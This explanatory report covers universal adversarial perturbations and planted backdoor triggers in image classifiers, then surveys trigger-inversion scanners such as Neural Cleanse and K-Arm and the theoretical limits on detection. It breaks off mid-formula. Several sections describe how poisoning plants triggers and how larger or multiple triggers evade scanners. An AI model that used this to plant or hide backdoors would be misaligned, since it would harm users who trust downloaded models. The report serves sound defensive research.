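# Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Backdoor Triggers

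## Universal perturbations, backdoor triggers and natural backdoors

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer on almost any input. A backdoor trigger is a pattern with much the same effect, but someone deliberately built the model's response to it. Researchers described both in image classifiers in 2016 and 2017. The two can look alike from the outside, because adding either pattern to a picture changes the label. They differ in the model's history, which a person who downloads the model from a stranger cannot see, so it matters whether anything in the model itself distinguishes them.

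### One perturbation for every image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. The list has ten classes for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and usually 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called weights, until its labels mostly match those people gave to a large set of example pictures.

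An attacker with access to one of these classifiers can usually compute a change to a given picture that is too faint for a person to notice but still flips the predicted label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The change is computed for that one picture, so the attacker has to run the computation again for the next one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single change could serve for all pictures at once. Write k(x) for the label of image x, and let v be an array of the same size as the image, which the attacker adds to it pixel by pixel. Then v is universal if

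‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  Pr[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random image of the kind the classifier handles. The left-hand condition keeps the perturbation small. The usual measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular bound, meaning that no pixel moves by more than 10 of its 255 brightness steps. The probability on the right is the fooling rate, and δ is the share of images on which the attacker will put up with failure. The comparison is with the classifier's own earlier label and not with the truth, so nobody needs correct labels to compute a UAP.

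The original algorithm starts from v = 0 and works through a set of sample images. Whenever an image keeps its label despite v, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that moves the image to the boundary where the label switches, adds that change to v, and projects v back inside the size bound if it is too large. It repeats this process until the fooling rate on the sample is high enough. With 10,000 sample images and a bound of 10 brightness steps, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images across six networks. For one of those networks, 500 sample images (fewer than one per class) were enough to change the labels of more than 30% of the validation images. After one network was trained further on perturbed images, a newly computed UAP still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%.

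The algorithm does not target a particular wrong label, yet the network assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant labels", which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the space of images. They also found that reshuffling the sample images produced a different perturbation each time, and five of these for the same network were almost perpendicular to one another. An untampered network therefore has many universal patterns, which tend to push images into a few classes. A search for a planted trigger also covers these patterns.

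A targeted UAP sends images to a class t that the attacker chooses. The fooling condition becomes Pr[ k(x + v) = t ] ≥ 1 − δ. This is stricter than the untargeted condition, because misclassified images need not land in t. Sarkar and Mahbub produced early examples in *UPSET and ANGRI* (2017). Targeted perturbations can work about as well as untargeted ones. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the attacker chooses both the class to attack and the class to send it to. The success rate on ImageNet rose sharply as the perturbation bound increased from 2.5 to 10 and leveled off near 90%.

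An adversarial patch need not be faint, but it is confined to a small region of the image, where the attacker may change pixels by any amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimized the contents of such a region to maximize the average log-probability of a target class over many images, with the patch at random places, scales and rotations. Averaging over images makes the patch universal. In their demonstration, a network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, it labeled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the optimized patch.

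### Planting a response in a model

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must be able to interfere with the model before it reaches its user. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it does well on test images the user has withheld. The attacker therefore has to preserve accuracy on ordinary images while making the network respond to a secret pattern.

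The standard description of a patch-like trigger is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the image with the trigger added, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern δ holds the trigger's colors. (By convention, δ also denotes the tolerated failure share, as it did above, but from here on it means the pattern.) The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays unchanged, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and a value such as 0.2 blends the pattern faintly into the image. An adversarial patch fits the same equation, with a mask that is zero outside a small region. Some triggers do not fit it, such as a color filter or a slight warping of the whole picture.

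In Gu and colleagues' simplest experiment, the mask has a single nonzero pixel, in the bottom right corner of a digit, and the pattern makes this pixel bright. They copied a random share of the MNIST training images, stamped the copies with the bright pixel and gave them a false label, such as "5" for every stamped 1. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained an ordinary network. Tampering with training examples in this way is called data poisoning. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network and sometimes a little below it. On stamped digits, the network failed to return the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. No clean image has a bright pixel in that corner, so testing the network on clean digits would not reveal the backdoor.

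In this example, 1 is the victim class, whose images the trigger flips, and 5 is the target class. Other backdoors make every class a victim. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the pattern that the model assigns to the target class. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as successes divided by trials. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) uses a corresponding measure for targeted UAPs, but leaves out images that already belong to the target class. Without this exclusion, a pattern that does nothing would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test. With it, the two measures are the same, and a high success rate does not by itself show that anyone planted a backdoor.

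Testing a trigger on an untampered model would show whether it is genuine. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) includes this test in its definition, which requires a genuine trigger to send most inputs to the target class on the tampered model but only a small share of them on a benign one. The condition is hard to check in practice because the owner of a downloaded network does not have the benign model. Ordinary triggers can also affect benign models. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs, the average accuracy of their benign detector fell from 90% to 82%. The detector they had trained to mislabel such signs at random had an average accuracy of 1.3% on them.

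### How the two compare

In their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call the universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has a backdoor's effect but is an intrinsic property of the model, even when nobody has backdoored it. They note two differences. The attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed far more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular target class.

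There is good evidence that backdoor attackers can choose their triggers freely. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers on stop signs, and their networks labeled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stamped signs, respectively, as speed limits. The triggers worked because of the training rather than any special property of the images. An attacker facing an untampered model has to use roughly the pattern that optimization produces, although Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dyed peace sign and kept much of its effect.

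The two attacks also differ in timing and in the access they require. A UAP attack happens after training and doesn't change the weights, while a planted backdoor is in the weights before the user runs the model. The taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), accordingly lists evasion (altering inputs to a finished model) and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks, though it classes both as violations of a model's integrity. To compute a UAP, the attacker needs the model or a reasonable substitute. A substitute can work, since a perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one network changed more than 53% of labels on each of five others. The poisoner needs to influence the data or the training but may never see the model. Li and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who controls less than 3% of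 the training text and knows nothing about the network's architecture or weights.

Size is a less clear sign of planting, because an attacker can choose a large trigger and an untampered network can have a small one. A planted trigger can be tiny, a single pixel out of 784 in the digit experiment, because training can teach a network to react to almost anything. Brown and colleagues found that a patch that reliably works on all images and in all positions has to be much larger than the changes needed to attack one image. Trigger inversion, the search for small universal patterns that many scanners rely on, builds on this difference in size. However, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares a planted patch covering 4.6% of the image with one found by optimization in an untampered network from the official PyTorch website. The unplanted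 patch covered 0.9% of the image and sent 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images to its target class.

That last figure also weakens the claim that backdoors are more reliable than UAPs. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *CUBA*, rate the success of targeted backdoors as "higher" and that of UAPs as "moderate", and describe the errors a UAP causes as random and beyond the attacker's control. This is fair to the 2016 definition but not to targeted UAPs or patches, which are designed to control the error. Both backdoors and UAPs have reported success rates in the low nineties. The digit backdoors, at over 99%, still outperform every UAP mentioned here, so backdoors probably do tend to be more reliable. Like the other differences, this is only a tendency, and testing it requires models whose history the experimenters know.

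### Three meanings of "natural"

The literature uses "natural backdoor" and "natural trigger" for things that have little to do with one another.

In this report, a natural backdoor is a trigger-like pattern that works on a model nobody tampered with. Tao and colleagues call these inherent backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program on detecting backdoors, calls the underlying weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" and lists as a primary concern that a detector could mistake them for an attack. Tao and colleagues define a model as having a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single transformation flips most victim images to the target class without changing what a person would see in them. The definition does not specify how the model came to respond this way. A targeted adversarial patch on an untampered model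 appears to meet it, so natural backdoors and targeted UAPs overlap.

Some researchers distinguish UAPs from natural backdoors, but they draw the line in different places. Tao and colleagues distinguish them by scope. They take UAPs to be faint, untargeted changes to pixels, while their inherent backdoors include patches, warps and changes of style. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), who study language models for program code in *Securing Code Understanding*, distinguish them by origin. They describe a natural trigger as a real feature of the training data, such as a variable name that happens to go with one label, which the model has learned as a shortcut. They describe a UAP as an artificial product of optimization that need not correspond to anything meaningful. This distinction is reasonable, and they report that dataset bias can be one cause of natural backdoors. However, they also find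 their triggers by optimization. A pattern found this way could be either, and deciding which requires further evidence about the training data.

Elsewhere, "natural" describes only how the trigger looks or reads. Gao and colleagues use the term for black-framed glasses that make a face-recognition system identify anyone wearing them as an administrator. The attacker still plants this backdoor, but uses an everyday object that arouses no suspicion as the trigger. Li and colleagues similarly use "natural" for trigger sentences that read like fluent prose.

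Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, use "natural backdoor" in a different sense. Photographs in public datasets often contain several objects, so an attacker can use one of them as a trigger without editing any images. If enough pictures of tables also show a pencil, relabeling those pictures as "chair" teaches a network to classify a table with a pencil as a chair. To find suitable objects, Wenger and colleagues drew a graph that links objects appearing in the same images and weights each link by the number of images they share. They looked for trigger objects with many strong links, then picked classes linked to the trigger but seldom to each other. Jeans were a good candidate because they appear with guitars, motorcycles, scarves and skateboards. On ten-class datasets built from the Open Images collection,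 with a fifth of the training data poisoned, the networks assigned 68% of images containing the trigger object to the target class, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. A more recent label-only attack, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), uses a generative network to find a suitable pattern of variation and needs to poison only 0.1% of the data.

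Networks that Wenger and colleagues trained without the backdoor classified 0% of the trigger images as the target class. Their "natural backdoors" therefore appear only when somebody changes the labels, while those of Tao and colleagues exist in models that nobody has tampered with. A scanner that reports tampering when it finds a backdoor would be correct for the jeans trigger, but it would raise a false alarm for the patch in the PyTorch network.

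## How trigger inversion searches a model for small universal patterns

The owner of a downloaded classifier usually lacks the trigger but has the network and some correctly labeled test images, which are all that trigger inversion needs. The method searches for a pattern that makes the network assign many images to one class, and reports the pattern as a possible trigger if it is suspiciously small. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, described the version of this search that most later scanners build on.

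### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse relies on the idea that a planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's target class. Making an ordinary network label every picture a stop sign normally requires overwriting much of each picture, because its contents are evidence for some other class. If an attacker has planted a backdoor with stop signs as the target, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger. If the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, the target class should require a much smaller change than the other classes do.

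To measure this, Neural Cleanse takes one class t at a time and solves

minimize over m and δ:  average over x of L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ ), t )  +  λ‖m‖₁

The expression inside f is the image x stamped with the trigger that the mask m and the pattern δ define. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class t for the stamped image. It is near zero when that probability is close to one, and large when it is close to zero. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. For a mask of only zeros and ones, this is the number of covered pixels, so it is 16 for a 4×4 patch. The weight λ sets how much each covered pixel adds to the objective.

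The optimizer starts from a random mask and pattern. At each step, it calculates how small changes to their values would affect the total, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower it. The network's weights stay fixed. A small λ tends to produce a large pattern that works well, while a large λ tends to produce a tiny pattern that doesn't work. The program therefore adjusts λ during the search to keep the ASR on the clean images above 99%. The final mask size is an estimate of the smallest area that must be replaced to make the network classify nearly every image as t.

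Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, this took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping most of the searches early. They finished only the searches for the 100 classes with the smallest patterns at that point and for another 100 chosen at random, which gave them a range of ordinary sizes for comparison.

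### Comparing the classes

A mask size means little by itself, because it depends on the resolution of the images and on how different the classes are. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the classes of one network with each other. It takes the median of the mask sizes, then each size's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class gets an anomaly index:

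index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, a ten-class network has mask sizes of 20, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 115. The median is 101. The distances from it are 81, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 14, and their median is 6.5. The index of the first class is 81 ÷ (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 8.4, and the program flags that class, which is correct if someone planted a small trigger there.

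If the network is clean and its first class has a mask size of 75 instead of 20, the median and the MAD stay the same, and the index of that class is 26 ÷ 9.64, or about 2.7. This is still above 2, so the program wrongly reports a backdoor because one class is about a quarter easier to reach than is typical. The other nine invented sizes are so close together that the cutoff is about 82. The opposite error is just as easy to construct. If the first class has a planted trigger and a mask size of 85, its index is about 1.7 and the network passes.

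Wang and colleagues note that, assuming a normal distribution, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to a single class, but a scan tests all of them. Under the same assumption, a clean class would fall that far below the median about 2.3% of the time, so a clean ten-class network would have at least one such class about a fifth of the time if the classes were independent. False alarms seem to be rarer in practice, since every clean network in the paper's experiments stayed below 2, including the one with 1,283 classes. In the backdoored version of that network, however, the test flagged 23 untouched classes along with the real target. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because those classes are easier to attack and the user may want to know. That is reasonable for a test of vulnerability, but flagging untouched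 classes makes a flag weaker evidence of tampering.

The index still clearly separated backdoored networks from clean ones, and all six backdoored networks scored above 3. Four of them recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, and Wang and colleagues had poisoned their training data with a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from the developers of Trojan Attack, a method that designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons (the small computing units inside a network) and then retrains the network to respond to it. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

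### The same search on a clean network

The objective does not refer to how the network was trained. Its first term, the average cross-entropy, is also used in attacks on untampered networks. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average log-probability of the target class, which is how Brown and colleagues made their adversarial patch. They fixed the shape of the patch, whereas Neural Cleanse optimizes the shape and position and penalizes the area. On a clean network, the search therefore computes a targeted universal patch that is as small as the optimizer can make it.

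Such a pattern always exists. If the mask is 1 everywhere and δ is any picture that the network already assigns to t, every stamped image becomes that picture and the ASR is 100%. The search looks for a smaller pattern. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *TABOR* that for any target class and any deep network, the optimizer will end at some local optimum, a pattern that no small adjustment improves. On a clean network, they count that pattern as a false alarm.

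The search therefore cannot establish where a pattern came from. To conclude that someone planted a class's small universal pattern, a person scanning the network must also assume that planted triggers are unusually small compared with the patterns that untampered classes already have. Wang and colleagues state part of this assumption when they say that a trigger should be reasonably small to avoid detection. They mention universal perturbations only briefly, as work under a different threat model in which the victim network is uninfected. But someone scanning a stranger's network does not know which threat model applies.

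Attackers can break the assumption by using a larger trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this on a network for 43 kinds of traffic sign, enlarging the white square from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels on a 32×32 image. Above 14×14, or about a fifth of the image, the target class no longer stood out. The detection limit was 18% of the image for the digit network and 39% for the 1,283-class face network. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns of the untouched classes, which are larger when a network has more classes.

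In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found much tighter limits on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one common network design, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. They also doubt that attackers have much reason to keep triggers small, since nobody sees the trigger until the attack, when stealth may matter less.

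An attacker can also plant several backdoors. The outlier test assumes that most classes are untouched, and in the traffic-sign network it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still recovered all of the triggers, and their masks were smaller than those of the untouched classes, but there were too many small masks for any to count as an outlier.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when an untampered class has a very small pattern. The unplanted patch in the PyTorch network is one example, and surveys of downloaded models have found many more.

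### Steering the search toward planted triggers

Several later scanners keep the objective but try to make the search favor planted patterns. Liu and colleagues saw the need for this when they planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 network as the trigger for "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it returned a pattern that probably represents an airplane's wing. The runs differed only in their random starting points. For "deer", a class they had not backdoored, it returned something like antlers.

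Liu and colleagues' scanner, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), first tests the network's neurons one at a time. It feeds in an ordinary image, sets one neuron's output to a range of values, and records how each class's score changes. ABS flags a neuron if raising its output strongly raises the score of one class whatever the image shows. It then searches for an input pattern that activates the flagged neurons, and reports a backdoor if adding that pattern to images consistently makes the network assign them to that class. In most of the researchers' tests, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored networks using only one image per class.

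ABS relies on the assumption that a single neuron can activate the backdoor, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for more advanced attacks. It can also follow the wrong neurons. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored network in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th among the suspects, while ABS tested only the top ten. Stimulating a benign neuron, such as one that detects wings, may also raise the score for "airplane" just as stimulating a compromised neuron would. Liu and colleagues use the pattern search to rule out such neurons, but a strong natural feature can pass that test too.

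TABOR instead adds penalties for patterns that don't look like something an attacker would use. Guo and colleagues ran the basic search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign network and examined the results. Many of the false patterns were very large or consisted of scattered pixels, and some covered the sign itself. Patterns recovered from the real trigger often spread beyond its edges. They added four terms to the objective in response:

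- The size penalty covers the mask and also any color left in the pattern outside it.
- The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighboring mask values, so a compact patch costs less than the same number of separate pixels.
- The blocking penalty is the loss L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x ), true class ). It is high if the network can no longer recognize the image once the trigger's area has been blanked out, as happens when the trigger covers the sign.
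- The overlay penalty is L( f( m ⊙ δ ), t ), the loss for the trigger alone on an empty background. A pattern does well here if it produces the target class without any help from the image.

In its outlier test, TABOR also replaces mask size with a score that combines the pattern's area, smoothness and performance on these checks.

These terms reflect assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and symbols in a corner of the image, and the blocking penalty depends on that restriction. They also exclude natural backdoors from their goal because, they argue, ordinary defensive training removes most of them and they work less reliably in the real world. But a compact adversarial patch beside the main object would seem to satisfy all four terms, even if no one planted it as a trigger. When Shen and colleagues ran TABOR on networks from the TrojAI competition,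 its accuracy was 80% in the first round and 55% to 60% in the next three, and they reported a huge number of false alarms.

### Choosing which classes to search

Some backdoors affect only one victim class, so a scanner has to search every ordered pair of classes to find them. For a network with 23 classes, this adds 506 searches to the 23 for universal triggers. Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning one such network in 15 hours. Stopping most searches early is risky because the search for the real target class may progress slowly at first. Shen and colleagues show a case where the real target's pattern was still larger than those of most other classes after ten steps, so early stopping discarded that class.

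The K-Arm scanner treats the choice of which candidate to optimize next like a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play. Every class or pair first gets two short rounds of optimization. After that, the scanner usually continues with the candidate whose pattern is shrinking fastest or is already smallest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that candidates whose patterns shrink slowly at first still have a chance. A quick check beforehand keeps a class only if the network already scores it fairly high on most clean images, which tends to happen after training on many stamped images with that label. On ImageNet, this check reduced 1,000 candidates to 20.

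K-Arm also drops the comparison between classes and reports a backdoor if the smallest mask is below a fixed size. This avoids the problem with several planted triggers, but someone has to choose the threshold using networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The TrojAI results can show how false positives increase as the threshold rises.

K-Arm also adds a test of symmetry. Shen and colleagues describe a clean traffic-sign network in which a small pattern, resembling the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign, flips class 4 to class 20. Neural Cleanse and ABS both report this network as backdoored. But the two signs are similar, and a pattern of about the same size flips class 20 back to class 4. In a backdoored network, a small trigger flipped class 13 to class 1, but flipping class 1 to class 13 was much harder. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and favors pairs of classes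 that are easy to flip in only one. Adding this test raised its accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91% on rounds 2 to 4 of the competition, which is good evidence that natural patterns between similar classes had caused many of the errors.

The symmetry test covers only pairs of classes. Shen and colleagues say that universal backdoors are rarely confused with natural features, but the PyTorch patch was universal. They also think Neural Cleanse sometimes did worse because it searched every class so thoroughly that it found many small natural patterns in clean classes.

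### Searching better and more widely

Tao, Shen and colleagues improved the optimizer in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. They attribute much of Neural Cleanse's weakness to the way it multiplies the mask by the pattern, which creates many local optima. The search also tends to leave a faint mask over most of the image. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, one pattern for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most only slightly, and had an attack success rate of 66%. Its total mask size was modest because most of the mask values were small, but removing the faintest changes eventually stopped the pattern from working.

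Their method, usually called Pixel, replaces the mask with two variables for each pixel value, one for how much to brighten it and one for how much to darken it. Both pass through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at either end. One flat end stands for no change and the other for the largest possible change, and the optimizer tends to settle at one of them. A penalty on the sum of the changes pushes most pixels to the "no change" end. For the same plane-to-dog task, Pixel needed 39 pixels and had an ASR of 83%.

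The gain was larger on ImageNet. To make a normally trained network classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new turtle images. Pixel changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%. Over eight such pairs of classes, Pixel used between 30 and 60 times fewer pixels, and its average ASR was 62%, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this network, so these are natural backdoors, and they are much smaller than the ones Neural Cleanse found.

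A better optimizer also shrinks the patterns it recovers from real backdoors. In two TrojAI examples, Pixel's patterns covered 351 and 86 pixels, compared with 616 and 381 for Neural Cleanse. But a scanner relies on the difference in size between planted and natural patterns, and the better optimizer shrinks both. When Tao and colleagues used their optimizer in K-Arm, its accuracy on 300 TrojAI networks rose by only 2 percentage points, though it was already nearly 90%. The optimizer made more difference on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. On all four WaNet networks they tested, the Neural Cleanse index stayed below 2, while Pixel's was between 2.25 and 3.15.

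A fixed patch of pixels is still a poor description of a color filter or a warp. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, conclude that limits on size in the image miss such triggers and that the search should also use the network's internal features. Much of the same team then built *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which looks for a different way of representing the image in which the trigger does become a simple patch. Its version of the trigger equation is

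x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ δ )

The function φ converts the image into the other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary equation. UNICORN uses a neural network for each function and trains both while it searches for m and δ.

With so much freedom, the search could easily turn every image into something else, so UNICORN adds constraints. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly reproduce it, the mask may cover at most about 10% of that representation, and the stamped image must look similar to the original. UNICORN also takes the part of the network's internal activity that the candidate trigger controls, combines it with the rest of the activity from a different, clean image, and requires that the network still choose the target class. Without this last constraint, the search finds general transformations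 that have little to do with the backdoor. In one set of tests, removing it reduced the average ASR of the recovered triggers from 94% to 65%.

The table gives detection accuracy from the UNICORN experiments. Each kind of trigger had 20 backdoored networks, tested alongside 20 clean ones.

| Scanner | Pixel patterns | Color filters | Warping | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 1 of 20 |
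| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 72.5% | 0 of 20 |
| TABOR | 92.5% | 55% | 50% | 3 of 20 |
| UNICORN | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 1 of 20 |

The older scanners missed nearly all of the filter backdoors, so they did little better than chance on them. UNICORN found these backdoors without flagging more clean networks than Neural Cleanse did. That is encouraging, but 20 clean networks are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely. A wider search also covers more natural backdoors, since those in untampered networks can be warps or style changes.

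### Why the recovered pattern differs from the planted one

In the simplest cases, looking at the recovered pattern is nearly enough to tell whether a person designed it. For the four networks with poisoned training data, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered a pattern in the same corner as the planted white square and of roughly the same shape, but always smaller. The recovered mask size was 12 instead of 16 for digits, and 171 instead of 576 for one of the face networks.

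The size penalty explains part of this. If the network responds to half of the square, including the other half increases the penalty without improving the result, so the optimizer removes it. The network may also never have learned the exact trigger. Training only has to make it respond to stamped images, and a somewhat different shape or color may produce a stronger response than the original. The recovered patterns succeeded slightly more often than the planted ones. They also contained many colored pixels, although the trigger was pure white.

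Sometimes the search finds something else entirely, as with the airplane wing. If several triggers lead to the same class, a single run tends to find only one of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine identical squares at different positions in a traffic-sign network and needed three rounds of searching and repair to disable them all. If the planted trigger is a warp, a search for pixel patterns can at best find a substitute. Tao and colleagues think Pixel detected the WaNet networks because those networks had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines.

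The mismatch was greatest in the two Trojan Attack networks. The recovered patterns appeared in a different part of the image from the planted triggers, and their masks were about a sixth and an eleventh of the planted triggers' size. The neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern and those that responded to the planted trigger shared only about a tenth of their combined neurons, whereas in the networks with poisoned data the two sets were largely the same. When Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of one of the Trojan Attack networks, starting with those most tied to the recovered pattern, that pattern's ASR fell to 10%, but the planted trigger still worked 87% of the time.

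They explain that Trojan Attack disturbs neurons it does not target, which leaves the network open to a range of patterns, and the search returns the smallest. A natural pattern that predated the attack would look much the same on these measures, so telling the two apart required a clean copy of the same network. No class in that copy had an index above 2, so the tampering probably did make the target class easier to reach.

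## Theoretical limits on telling a planted trigger from a natural one

An auditor seldom has a clean copy of the suspect network for comparison. Theoretical work suggests that no scanner can detect every possible backdoor without one, though the arguments rest on different assumptions about the data, the attacker and the scanner's computing power.

### Triggers as ordinary features

Many defenses treat poisoned training images as outliers and borrow their methods from robust statistics, the study of partly corrupted data. Those methods require a rough description of how the clean data are distributed. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody has such a description for photographs. They argue that without one, a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data.

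In one of their examples, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". In another, they left ImageNet unchanged. Networks trained on it tend to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture, so the ball is a trigger by most definitions. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) extends the point from data to models and reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor.

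These examples are not a theorem, but the hat case is hard to refute. Suppose an attacker produces a training set full of cats in hats, and an honest collector happens to gather the same images with the same labels. Training then gives the same networks, so no test of the data or the network can distinguish the two cases, and only records of how the images were collected could.

Every defense must therefore rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Other defenses rely on poisoned images forming a separate cluster in the network's activations, or on those images not improving accuracy on clean ones. Attackers have found ways to evade both of these other kinds of defense.

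Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how strongly networks favor the given label of a new image with the feature, on average, after training on exactly k images that have it. Strength is thus the effect of one more example. The assumption is that, at a chosen point in the range of k, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other equally common feature by a fixed margin. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

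They prove that, under this assumption and given accurate estimates of how each training image affects each prediction, the poisoned images are the unique solution of an optimization problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they approximate the solution. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data, scored every image, removed the highest-scoring tenth (a fifth in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell about 2 to 3 percentage points.

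The assumption failed at first in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the poisoned images were already enough for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images they had poisoned.

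This method needs the training set, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't use it. It also doesn't show whether a feature was planted or natural. On a clean training set, the strongest feature would be a natural one, perhaps tennis balls, and the method would pick out the images that contain it.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as guessing the result of a coin toss. On heads, the training set consists of N examples from a clean distribution P₀. On tails, an attacker replaces each of these examples with probability γ, drawing the replacement from another distribution P_b. After training, the detector receives the model and some fresh clean examples and must decide whether the coin landed heads or tails. Its risk is the probability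 of a wrong answer, so random guessing has a risk of 1/2.

The analysis also covers detectors with more information. One is given the training set, another is also given the exact P₀, and a third is given both distributions. Anything that defeats a better-informed detector also defeats an auditor who has only the model.

For the detector that knows both distributions,

risk ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b)

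TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. This limit is mild, since with 50,000 training examples and γ at 1%, it allows a risk of 10% once the distance reaches 0.0016.

If the detector doesn't know P_b, the limit becomes severe. Pichler and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, even if the attacker's distribution hardly overlaps with the clean one. When the number of possible examples is finite but large, N must be at least roughly

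√( r · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

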